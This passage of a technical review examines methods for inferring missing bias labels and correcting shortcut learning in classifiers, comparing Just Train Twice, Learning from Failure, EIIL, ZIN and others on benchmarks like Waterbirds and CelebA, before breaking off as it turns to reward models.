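Whether 95% accuracy is enough for bias labels depends on how many of the examples are conflicting. A 5% error rate hardly matters when 40% are conflicting, but it ruins the balancing when only 1% are. As a rule of thumb, half of the examples labeled conflicting are mislabeled once the error rate equals the share of conflicting examples.

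Partial balancing can still help. If both classes end up with 25% conflicting examples, the attribute matches the class 75% of the time and contributes ln 3 ≈ 1.10 to the log-odds, down from 2.94 before balancing. A core feature that is 90% reliable contributes 2.20, so it would outweigh the shortcut when the two disagree.

The type of error also matters. For balancing, it is usually better to miss some conflicting examples than to label many aligned ones as conflicting. Suppose a predictor misses half of the 50 conflicting examples but never mislabels an aligned one. Balancing still gives a class with 51% conflicting examples, although the model has fewer of them to learn from. If the predictor instead finds all 50 but mislabels 5% of the aligned examples, balancing brings the share to only 26%.

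This makes it less clear that Nam and colleagues' separate thresholds are an improvement. The next table uses their CelebA predictors with labels for 10% of the validation set. The last two columns are calculated from the predictors' accuracy and the 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men in the training set.

| Predictor trained on | Accuracy on blond women | Accuracy on blond men | Share of men among images labelled "blond man" | Share of men in the blond class after balancing |
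|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 97.0% | 70.4% | 59% | 30% |
| Also its own guesses, one threshold | 98.8% | 76.4% | 79% | 40% |
| Also its own guesses, separate thresholds | 95.1% | 83.6% | 51% | 26% |

Nam and colleagues prefer separate thresholds because they make the predictor better at recognising blond men. But separate thresholds quadruple the mistakes on blond women, who are 16 times as common, so nearly half of the people the predictor labels as blond men are women. Simple balancing would probably work better with a single threshold.

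Yet group DRO reached 90.0% worst-group accuracy with these impure labels, possibly because it can give the "blond man" group more than an equal share of the weight. Another possible reason is that the mistakes are not random. If the women the predictor mislabels as men lack the features that a hair-colour model associates with women, they could be useful training examples for the same reason as blond men.

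### Replacing uncertain guesses with random labels

*Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels* (Jung, Chun and Moon, 2021) studies the same problem in fairness research, where labels for ethnicity or gender may be missing because privacy law protects them. One task is to sort portraits from UTKFace, a collection of over 20,000 faces, into three age ranges without favouring any of four ethnic groups. When only 10% of the portraits had ethnicity labels, training a fairness method on those alone produced a less fair model than ordinary training on all the portraits.

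Like Nam and colleagues, they train a predictor on the labelled examples. They use 80% of these for training and the other 20% to choose the confidence threshold that best separates the predictor's correct guesses from its wrong ones. Guesses above the threshold become pseudo-labels. Every other example gets a random label, drawn according to how common each group is among labelled examples of the same class.

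Random labels sound like a strange way to deal with uncertainty, but they have a useful property. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(x\mid a,y)=\frac{P(a\mid x,y)\,P(x\mid y)}{P(a\mid y)}.$$

If the label for $x$ is a random draw from $P(a\mid y)$, the first factor in the numerator equals the denominator, leaving $P(x\mid y)$ for every group $a$. The example then counts equally towards every group's accuracy and cannot affect the measured gap between groups. Something similar holds for reweighting. The average independence weight of such an example is

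$$\sum_a P(a\mid y)\,\frac{P(y)P(a)}{P(y,a)}=\sum_a P(a)=1,$$

the same as in ordinary training. A few examples will still get large weights by chance, and the shortcut keeps its original strength among the randomly labelled examples.

The predictor's accuracy on UTKFace declined slowly as labels became scarcer:

| Share of training data with labels | 80% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
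| Accuracy when trusting every guess | 87.9% | 86.1% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| Accuracy with random labels for uncertain cases | 87.2% | 85.8% | 82.6% | 75.2% |

Random labels made the pseudo-labels slightly less accurate but usually made the final model fairer. Jung and colleagues also replaced only the predictor's wrong guesses with random labels, which they could do because they knew the true labels. This made the final model much fairer than the original guesses did. So systematic mistakes seem to do more harm than random ones, at least for the fairness penalty they tested. This is some evidence against the idea that the mistakes on CelebA helped because they were not random.

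They also tested whether a fully labelled dataset can supply labels for another. A predictor trained on UTKFace labelled 73,377 extra portraits from FairFace, a collection designed to be balanced. Adding these portraits to a fairness method's training data reduced the largest accuracy gap between ethnic groups from 25.0 to 19.5 points. However, adding them to ordinary training, which used no ethnicity labels, reduced the gap from 39.0 to 24.0 points. In this test, more varied images reduced the gap about as much as complete labels on UTKFace alone.

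### Ten labelled images per group

Networks pretrained on very large image collections can reduce the number of labels further. Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *SpurCon*, don't train a predictor at all. For each group, an expert annotates ten images, and a pretrained network turns each one into a vector of features $z$. With two classes, this gives 20 vectors for each value $s$ of the bias attribute, and their average $\mu^{(s)}$ serves as a prototype. Every other image gets the label of the prototype it most resembles:

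$$\hat s=\arg\max_s\frac{z\cdot\mu^{(s)}}{\|z\|\,\|\mu^{(s)}\|}.$$

The attributes were backgrounds in Waterbirds, medical devices in chest X-rays from CheXpert, and rulers in photographs of skin lesions from ISIC 2020. The AUC in the table measures how well the method recognises the attribute. The other columns show worst-group accuracy for a logistic regression on the pretrained features, for the same regression with group weights based on the guessed labels, and for the full method.

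| Dataset | AUC of the guessed labels | Without weights | Reweighted | SpurCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 95.4% | 58.1% | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CheXpert | 97.3% | 35.6% | 71.0% | 73.0% |
| ISIC 2020 | 80.9% | 0.0% | 58.6% | 65.0% |

Reweighting with the guessed labels accounts for most of the improvement on all three datasets. SpurCon additionally trains a small network that gives similar features to images of the same patient and class when only the bias attribute differs, so it also needs to know which images belong to the same patient. (For Waterbirds, it uses the bird species instead.)

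The CheXpert labels are much less accurate for the rare groups than their AUC of 97.3% suggests. The method labelled 344 healthy X-rays as showing a device, but only 221 really do, so at least 123 of those labels (36%) must be wrong. It also labelled only 307 collapsed lungs as having no device, although there are 690. AUC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common the attribute is.

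Collecting 40 labelled images may also take more work than checking 40 images. In the CheXpert training and validation data, only 1.3% of healthy X-rays show a device, and only 4.1% of X-rays with a collapsed lung don't. Someone checking images of each class at random would need to look at about 790 healthy X-rays to find ten with a device, and about 240 X-rays with a collapsed lung to find ten without one. Together, these are still only 3% of the 34,200 images.

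Nadir and colleagues then added random errors to the ISIC labels. Worst-group accuracy fell from 65.0% to 64.0% when they corrupted 10% of the expert's annotations, and to 58.9% when they corrupted 20%. With the same shares of the final guessed labels corrupted, it was 60.8% and 54.7%, respectively. The last figure is below the 58.6% that simple reweighting achieved, but reweighting used the uncorrupted guesses.

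Averaging probably explains why errors in the annotations do less harm than errors in the final labels. If 20% of the annotations for each attribute value are wrong, each prototype becomes a mixture of 80% of the right average and 20% of the other one. The two prototypes move closer together, but the direction between them stays the same, so most images are still closest to the right one. Averaging does not reduce the effect of an error in a final label. The exact differences are uncertain because the smallest group in the ISIC test set has 27 images, so one image can change its accuracy by 3.7 points.

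### Labels from clustered explanations

If nobody has labelled any examples but an expert would recognise the shortcut, the expert may be able to label whole clusters of images at once. Delzer and Bender tested this with spectral relevance analysis, which maps the features a biased network relied on in each image and groups similar maps together. An expert then inspects the clusters and decides which reflect the shortcut.

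Label accuracy depended heavily on the shortcut. In artificial images where the class was the brightness of a small square and the shortcut was the brightness of the background, 82% to 100% of the labels in each group were right. In a smile-detection task where the shortcut was the opacity of a watermark, only 20% and 58% of the labels were right in the two rare groups. For gender in the CelebA hair-colour task, the method gave no reliable labels, and the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender.

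The method also required a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots, after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who doesn't already know the shortcut could do the same.

They ran four correction methods, once with true labels and once with clustered labels. Two of the methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, find the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the bias attribute. P-ClArC removes this direction, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for being sensitive to it. Each cell shows accuracy averaged equally over the four groups, first with true labels and then with clustered ones. "One rare group" means that the shortcut was rare in only one class.

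| Dataset | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Squares, one rare group | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
| Smiles, two rare groups | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
| Tissue images, one rare group | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
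| Ovarian follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

On average over these five datasets, group DRO did about one point worse with clustered labels than with true ones, and the other three methods each did three to four points worse. The true drop is larger, because the table leaves out four cases in which clustering gave no usable labels. Differences within single rows are hard to interpret. On the first dataset, for example, RR-ClArC did seven points better with clustered labels, even though they were almost identical to the true ones. In every dataset except the follicle data, each rare group had only two validation images, so the choice of the best model depended partly on chance.

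### Training directly on a few labelled examples

Another option is to retrain the last layer on the labelled examples, without pseudo-labels. The rarest group then limits the size of the balanced set. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, that set had eight images per group, or 93 per group for the ovarian follicles.

Retraining with 93 images per group raised average group accuracy by 10.2 points. With eight images per group, the change ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 7.9. It was below one point on both versions of the hair-colour task, where eight portraits are hardly enough to represent all blond men.

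Another explanation, besides the small number of images, is that they came from the original training data, which Kirichenko and colleagues had found to work less well than held-out data. Most of the networks already classified all 32 images correctly, so retraining had almost nothing to correct. On the follicles, by contrast, accuracy on the retraining images started at 81.6%. The experiments don't establish a minimum number of labels, but they suggest that when only a few images can be labeled, it is better to choose ones the network has not yet seen.

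Pseudo-labels avoid this limit because they let the final model learn from every rare example the predictor finds. They seem the better choice when the attribute is easy to recognise, as backgrounds are. If the attribute is hard to recognise and the labelled set has dozens of examples per group, last-layer retraining has the advantage of adding no wrong labels.

### When the missing labels are not a random sample

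Nam and colleagues took their labelled examples from the benchmarks' validation sets, which come from the same sources as the training data. In practice, the labels are more likely to come from one hospital that recorded an attribute when the others didn't. Jung and colleagues warn that their method can perform worse if the attribute is distributed differently in the labelled and unlabelled data, but they did not test this.

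Predicted bias labels can become less reliable at another hospital even if the predictor's error rate stays the same. Suppose a predictor of chest drains is wrong 5% of the time at every hospital, both for patients with a drain and for those without. At the hospital with labels, half of the patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, so 95% of the "no drain" labels in this class are right. At another hospital, 95% of these patients have a drain, so only half of the "no drain" labels are right. A check at the first hospital would not reveal this. Random labels for uncertain cases don't solve the problem, because they would follow the first hospital's proportions. The predictor may also be less accurate elsewhere, for example if other hospitals use different drains or scanners.

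Treating a missing record as a "no" is even worse. If 950 of 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs show a drain, but staff recorded only half of the drains, the "no drain" group would contain 525 images, 475 of which do show a drain. After balancing, images that actually have no drain would carry only 4.8% of the total weight, compared with 5% before, so the balancing would achieve nothing.

Jung and colleagues suggest training the attribute predictor with methods designed for such shifts, including group DRO. A simpler precaution is to spread the labels across hospitals. A hundred labels from five hospitals are probably more useful than a hundred from one, because they show whether the attribute looks different elsewhere and roughly how common it is there. If the conflicting examples are very rare at some hospital, the most useful extra labels are for the images that the predictor has put in the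 rare group there. Checking those by hand removes the most damaging errors, and there are usually few enough to check.

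## Can missing bias labels be inferred from a model's mistakes?

An attribute predictor needs at least a few examples with bias labels. If there are none, a model's own mistakes may replace them. If a first network has learned little besides the shortcut, most of its errors will be on bias-conflicting examples, and a second network can train with more weight on those.

### Which feature a network learns first

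Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Learning from Failure*, using coloured handwritten digits. Each digit had its own typical colour in 99% of the training images. The researchers trained some networks to recognise the digit and others to recognise the colour, then tested them on images in which digit and colour were unrelated.

The networks trained to recognise the digit were right 50.3% of the time, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data, while those trained to recognise the colour were right almost 100% of the time with either kind of training data. The correlation was equally strong in both tasks, but it reduced accuracy only when the bias attribute was easier to learn than the right answer. The pattern was the same for photographs of objects with different kinds of image corruption. The correlation cut accuracy from 80.0% to 22.7% for recognising the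 object, and from 99.6% to 98.3% for recognising the corruption.

The harmful correlations were also visible in the training loss. The loss on bias-aligned images quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting images rose at first and began to fall only after the network had fitted the bias-aligned ones. With the harmless correlations, the two losses were almost indistinguishable. So the shortcuts that are easiest to detect this way are also the ones that do the most damage. However, each of these datasets has a single, very strong shortcut.

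### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turned the assumption into a simple procedure:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a limited number of epochs, $T$.
2. Collect all the training examples it misclassifies. These form the error set $E$.
3. Build a larger training set that contains every example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
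4. Train a new network on the larger set in the ordinary way.

The second network therefore minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(f(x),y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(f(x),y).$$

Training of the first network has to stop early, because a large network eventually fits every training example and then makes no errors to collect. On Waterbirds, values of $T$ between 40 and 60 epochs worked well, and shorter or longer training gave worse results.

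The error set looks quite different from a list of bias-conflicting images. The table shows its approximate make-up on Waterbirds, calculated from the proportions that Liu and colleagues report. The last column shows how many images the second network would train on if $\lambda$ were 50.

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Count with $\lambda=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,694 |
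| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 3,516 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 7,721 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 2,457 |

The first network's mistakes include most of the waterbirds on land but only about a third of the landbirds on water. More than half of the mistakes are waterbirds on water, whose background matches their class. Even so, the odds ratio between bird and background falls from 359 to about 3.3, so the background becomes a much weaker cue.

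Liu and colleagues suspect that the error set includes waterbirds on water because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. In the example with $\lambda=50$, leaving them out would reduce the waterbirds' share of the training set from 59% to 33%, and waterbirds would then appear on land more often than landbirds do. So part of the benefit seems to come from balancing the classes. The choice of images within each group matters little. When Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy was still 86.0%.

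The table below gives their worst-group accuracies on the four standard benchmarks. Nam and colleagues based the Learning from Failure method on their observations.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
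| Group DRO (with training labels) | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. The gains were much smaller in the 2021 comparison by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, who tuned ordinary training more thoroughly. Its mean worst-group accuracy there was 74.1%, barely better than ordinary training and worse than reweighting the classes.

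The error set has to stay fixed for a while. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with the second network's current mistakes every 50 epochs, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds did not suffer, but replacing it every 10 epochs lowered accuracy to 77.1%. Frequent replacement likely hurts because the second network soon stops relying on the background, so its mistakes no longer show which images have mismatched backgrounds.

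### Learning from Failure and EIIL

Learning from Failure trains both networks at the same time and uses a different loss for the first to keep it biased. If $p$ is the probability the first network gives to the right class, its loss is $(1-p^q)/q$ for some $q$ between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is $p^q$ times that of the usual cross-entropy loss, so examples the network already gets right have more influence, which reinforces whatever it learned first. With $q=0.7$, an example with $p=0.9$ has almost five times the influence, relative to cross-entropy, of one with $p=0.1$.

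The second network weights each example by

$$W(x)=\frac{\text{CE}_B(x)}{\text{CE}_B(x)+\text{CE}_D(x)},$$

where $\text{CE}_B$ is the cross-entropy loss of the biased network and $\text{CE}_D$ that of the second, debiased one. Suppose the second network is still undecided about two waterbirds and gives each a probability of 50%. If the biased network gives the right class 95% for the bird on water and 5% for the bird on land, their weights are 0.07 and 0.81.

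When 99.5% of the coloured digits had their typical colour, this raised accuracy on unbiased images from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which used the colour labels, reached 59.7%.

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) uses the first model to divide the data rather than weight it. Its method, EIIL, trains a reference model in the ordinary way, then splits the training set into two "environments" so that the same output from the reference model goes with different classes in each. Finally, it trains a new model with a method that needs divided data, such as group DRO or invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that predict the class in the same way in every environment.

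If the reference model uses only the background, one ideal split puts all bias-aligned images in one environment and all bias-conflicting images in the other. A water background then always means "waterbird" in the first environment and "landbird" in the second, while a webbed foot means "waterbird" in both. Creager and colleagues found roughly this split on Waterbirds, where EIIL improved worst-group accuracy by 18% over ordinary training. They also proved that the contrast between environments is greatest when the reference model uses only the shortcut. If the model also uses the core feature, the method may still work, but this guarantee does not apply.

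### Two shortcuts, learned at different times

UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and a co-occurring object, and networks learn them at different speeds. Li and colleagues measured how often an ordinary network's predictions agreed with each shortcut on balanced validation images, where chance agreement is 50%. After one epoch, the predictions agreed with the background on 82.6% of images and with the object on 60.6%. After two epochs, the figures were about equal, at 71.2% and 71.8%.

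Which images the network misclassifies therefore depends on when training stops. A network that used only the background would misclassify the 400 training images with a mismatched background. The object matches the class in 380 of those, so repeating them would not weaken the object shortcut.

The results follow this timing. The table shows in-distribution accuracy and the three gaps. It lists Just Train Twice and EIIL twice, once with the first model trained for one epoch and once with it trained for two. DebiAN, which also trains without bias labels, updates its first and second networks together.

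| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Learning from Failure | 97.2 | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 |
| Just Train Twice, 1 epoch | 95.9 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, 2 epochs | 94.6 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL, 1 epoch | 95.5 | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, 2 epochs | 95.5 | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
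| DebiAN | 98.0 | −14.9 | −10.5 | −69.0 |

With one epoch, Just Train Twice and EIIL reduced the background gap but increased the object gap, and with two epochs they did the opposite. Someone without labels for both attributes could not see that the extra epoch changed which shortcut the methods reduced, or know which setting to prefer.

As with true labels for only one attribute, a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that the network relies more on that shortcut. Just Train Twice with one epoch classified 82.6% of images correctly when only the object mismatched and 55.8% when both the object and the background did. The average is 69.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. So the network handled mismatched objects better overall, and lost only the help that matching backgrounds had given. For most purposes this would be an improvement, though Li and colleagues count it as a failure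 because the object gap grew.

On ImageNet, where Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer, none of these methods reduced reliance on watermarks. A watermark lowered accuracy by 25.4 points with ordinary retraining, 26.2 with Learning from Failure, 26.4 with Just Train Twice and DebiAN, and 33.5 with EIIL. One likely reason is that the watermark helps with only one class in a thousand. Most of the network's mistakes are unrelated to it, so they are of little use for identifying which images have one.

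### When the mistakes are in the labels

A model's prediction can also differ from a label because the label is wrong. Mislabelled examples have a high loss too, so methods that select examples based on the model's mistakes will give them extra weight.

As a rough calculation, suppose 10% of the class labels in Waterbirds are flipped at random and the first network predicts from the background alone. Its predictions would then differ from the labels on about 456 of the 4,555 bias-aligned images, all mislabelled, and on 216 of the 240 bias-conflicting images, all correctly labelled. The error set would have 672 images, 68% of them mislabelled. With $\lambda=50$, about 60% of the examples in the enlarged training set would have the wrong label, and the second network would fit this set best by calling landbirds waterbirds. Tuning would presumably prevent this by leading to a much smaller $\lambda$,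 but the real bias-conflicting images would then also get little extra weight.

In October 2026, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* tested several methods on such data, including its own, POTER. AFR, the closest of them to Just Train Twice, retrains the last layer with extra weight on high-loss examples. KNN-RAD tries to correct wrong labels before retraining the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for different shares of flipped labels.

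| Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |

AFR lost almost 30 points with only 10% of the labels flipped. Picking the wrong examples may not explain all of that loss, because group DRO also did badly even though it had the true group of every training image. The experiment did not include Just Train Twice.

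POTER avoids using mistakes. It starts from a small validation set with correct classes and bias labels, and builds a reference set that consists mainly of bias-conflicting images. Within each class, it then uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move one collection of points onto another, to compare the training images with the reference images. The cost of moving a point is the squared distance between the features a pretrained network computes. The calculation gives each training image $i$ a value $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image counted for more. The image's weight is

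$$w_i=\frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ makes the weights more unequal. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" doesn't look like a waterbird on land, so it is far from the reference images and gets a small weight.

POTER also performed better when the wrong labels were concentrated in the rare groups. With 60% of the labels in those groups wrong, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 78.3%, compared with 7.5% for KNN-RAD. But the paper assumes a clean validation set with bias labels, and POTER needs these labels to calculate its training weights as well as to choose settings.

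One popular benchmark, a two-class version of the coloured digits, mostly avoids this problem even though 25% of its labels disagree with the digit's shape. Its designers chose each colour to fit the noisy label, so a network that follows colour makes mistakes just as often on images with right labels as on images with wrong ones. As a result, 25% of the labels in the error set are wrong, the same share as in the whole dataset. This may be why Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 67.3% on it, compared with 3.4% for ordinary training.

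### Bias labels used for tuning

Just Train Twice doesn't use bias labels in training, but Liu and colleagues chose $T$, $\lambda$, the learning rate and the strength of regularisation by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires them. They also tried choosing the settings by average accuracy:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
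|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 44.1 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |

When tuned without bias labels, Just Train Twice did about as well as the ordinary networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained in 2019, and Learning from Failure did considerably worse. The settings that maximise average accuracy tend to have weaker regularisation and longer training, the conditions in which example weights lose their effect.

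Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found the same for every method in their comparison. The next table shows mean worst-group accuracy over the four benchmarks, with and without bias labels in the validation set.

| Method | Bias labels in training? | With validation labels | Without | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.5 | 57.9 | 15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1 | 54.4 | 19.7 |
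| Class reweighting | No | 76.2 | 63.1 | 13.1 |
| Class subsampling | No | 69.6 | 45.2 | 24.4 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4 | 61.2 | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 | 14.9 |

With no bias labels, Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training, and class reweighting performed best. Labels for the validation set alone helped more than labels for the training set alone. Ordinary training with validation labels reached 73.5%, while the best method with only training labels reached 68.4%.

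Tuning Just Train Twice takes few labels. On Waterbirds, it did as well with a tenth of the validation set (119 images) as with all of it, although worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0% with half that many. On CelebA, 993 images were enough. It is harder to know which attribute to label, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult in real applications. The method therefore offers much less to people who don't know what the shortcut is.

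### Two worlds with the same data

In theory, too, mistakes can't replace bias labels in general. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) explains why with two imaginary worlds. In both, the data are handwritten digits of two shapes and two colours, collected in two equally sized environments, and each image has one of two labels. In the shape world, shape determines the label, apart from some noise, and colour is a shortcut. In the colour world, these roles are reversed.

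| | Shape world | Colour world |
|---|---|---|
| Shape matches the label in environments 1 and 2 | 75%, 75% | 80%, 70% |
| Colour matches the label in environments 1 and 2 | 80%, 90% | 85%, 85% |
| Pooled data: both match | 63.75% | 63.75% |
| Pooled data: only the colour matches | 21.25% | 21.25% |
| Pooled data: only the shape matches | 11.25% | 11.25% |
| Pooled data: neither matches | 3.75% | 3.75% |

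The core feature is equally reliable in both environments, while the reliability of the shortcut changes. Once someone pools the images and forgets which environment each came from, the two worlds look the same. The argument then has four premises:

1. The training method receives only the pooled images and their labels.
2. These have the same distribution in both worlds.
3. A method that receives the same data produces the same model, or the same range of models if training involves chance.
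4. The shape world needs a model that follows the shape, and the colour world needs one that follows the colour.

So no method can find the right model in both worlds. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two distributions are exactly equal. The argument doesn't require a perfect correlation either. All four combinations of matching and mismatching features occur in the data, so it includes bias-conflicting examples, but nothing in it shows which ones they are.

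Lin and colleagues trained several methods in both worlds and tested them on images in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. Only IRM was given the environment labels.

| Method | Environment labels? | Test accuracy, shape world | Test accuracy, colour world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
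| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Ordinary training on the core feature alone | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

Ordinary training follows the colour in both worlds, because it is the more reliable cue in the pooled data. This is a mistake in the shape world and correct in the colour world. EIIL assumes that whatever ordinary training has learned is the shortcut, so it turns to the shape in both worlds. It does as well as IRM where this assumption is true and fails badly where it is false. Only IRM does well in both, because it can see which feature's reliability changes between environments. (Its environment labels are not bias labels, since they record where an image came from and not its colour or shape.)

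The general theorem extends the example to any data pooled from several environments in which a shortcut is present. A different process could have generated exactly the same distribution, with at least part of the shortcut among the core features, which Lin and colleagues define as the direct causes of the label.

Li and colleagues cite this theorem twice. In one place, they correctly say that removing shortcuts without any "inductive biases" (assumptions built into the method) is theoretically impossible. In the other, they omit that qualification and call inferring pseudo-labels theoretically impossible, which overstates the theorem. It rules out only a method that works for every possible dataset, so a method could still work on a particular one, such as Waterbirds.

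### When the assumption is good enough

The obvious reply is that a method doesn't have to work in every possible world to be useful. If shortcuts are usually simpler than core features in real datasets, methods that rely on this will usually work. Lin and colleagues accept this point and believe such assumptions explain why existing methods improved results on the data their developers considered. They ask only that developers state the assumptions openly.

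Evidence on how often the assumption holds is mixed. On CelebA, the first network of Just Train Twice misclassified 94.7% of the blond men. On MultiNLI, where the shortcut is mild, its mistakes were much less informative. It misclassified roughly 60,000 of the 206,000 sentence pairs, and the worst group made up 2.2% of those, compared with 1.0% of all the training data.

Lin and colleagues also tried three tasks with real data:

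- In classifying land cover from satellite data, with training data from outside Africa and test data from Africa, accuracy was 58.3% for ordinary training, 61.7% for Learning from Failure and 64.8% for EIIL.
- In recognising smiles in CelebA when smiling correlated with gender, the lowest test accuracy was 47.6% for ordinary training, 44.4% for Learning from Failure and 50.5% for EIIL.
- In predicting the prices of houses built after 1950 from those of older ones, EIIL's mean squared error was about twice that of ordinary training (0.96 against 0.48).

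EIIL thus clearly improved results on one task, made little difference on another and made results worse on the third. A user could not have predicted from the training data which of these would happen.

Newer methods do better on the standard benchmarks. The October 2026 paper on optimal transport compares several that need no bias labels for the training set, including GIC, a 2024 method that infers groups, and LEIA, a method from 2026. The table gives their worst-group accuracy.

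| Method | Bias labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 62.6 | 47.7 | 58.6 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 83.8 | 81.5 | 69.3 |
| AFR | Validation | 90.4 | 82.0 | 68.7 |
| GIC | Validation | 86.3 | 89.4 | 72.5 |
| LEIA | Validation | 90.7 | 85.0 | 72.9 |
| POTER | Validation | 90.9 | 90.4 | 71.0 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.6 | 89.3 | 69.0 |

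The best of these methods match group DRO without any bias labels in training. But all of them use bias labels for validation, so the results show how much a small labelled set can achieve, and it is still unknown how well the methods would do with no labels. Researchers also already know that the simple feature is the shortcut in these benchmarks. A fair test of the assumption would need datasets chosen without regard to whether the simple feature is a shortcut, including some where it is the right feature to use.

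### Using metadata instead

Premise 1 suggests another solution, which is to give the method more information than images and labels. Lin and colleagues propose using metadata that people often record anyway, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method, ZIN, uses this metadata to learn how to divide the examples into environments. It looks for the division in which the current model's features are least stable, and trains the model to do well without the unstable features.

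They prove that this finds the core features under two main conditions and some technical assumptions. First, once the core features are known, the metadata must carry no further information about the class. Second, for every shortcut, some division of the data by the metadata must change how well the shortcut predicts the class. EIIL can break the first condition because it assigns each example to an environment individually and can use the example's class to do so. It could put all waterbirds in one environment and all landbirds in the other, and then even the bird itself would seem to be an unstable cue.

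On the smile task, ZIN used other annotations of the portraits instead of gender labels. With one annotation, the lowest test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as with ordinary training. It rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for IRM with the true gender labels. The seven annotations included youth, eyeglasses and high cheekbones. Annotators probably mark high cheekbones more often when a person is smiling, which would violate the first condition, so the result is not a reliable test of the theory.

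On the land-cover task, using the location of each satellite reading as metadata gave 66.1% accuracy, while using climate data gave 62.5%. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the first condition, because climate helps determine what grows in a place. Choosing suitable metadata therefore requires knowing something about how it relates to the class, but doesn't require a list of the shortcuts.

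## Do these methods carry over to language models and reward models?

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so we can count how often a suspected shortcut matches each class. A language model writes free text, and almost any property of the prompt or the answer could be a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists ten types for models that learn from examples in their prompt, including particular words, writing style and the position of a passage. Each type is open-ended. For example, any word, number or sign can become a shortcut if it accompanies one label in the examples, so nobody could label every possible shortcut and balance the resulting groups.

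Questions answered in free text often have no single right answer, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and use these preferences in place of class labels.

### Length and flattery in preference data

A reward model is a model trained on human preferences to score answers. It gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. In the usual version, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

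$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

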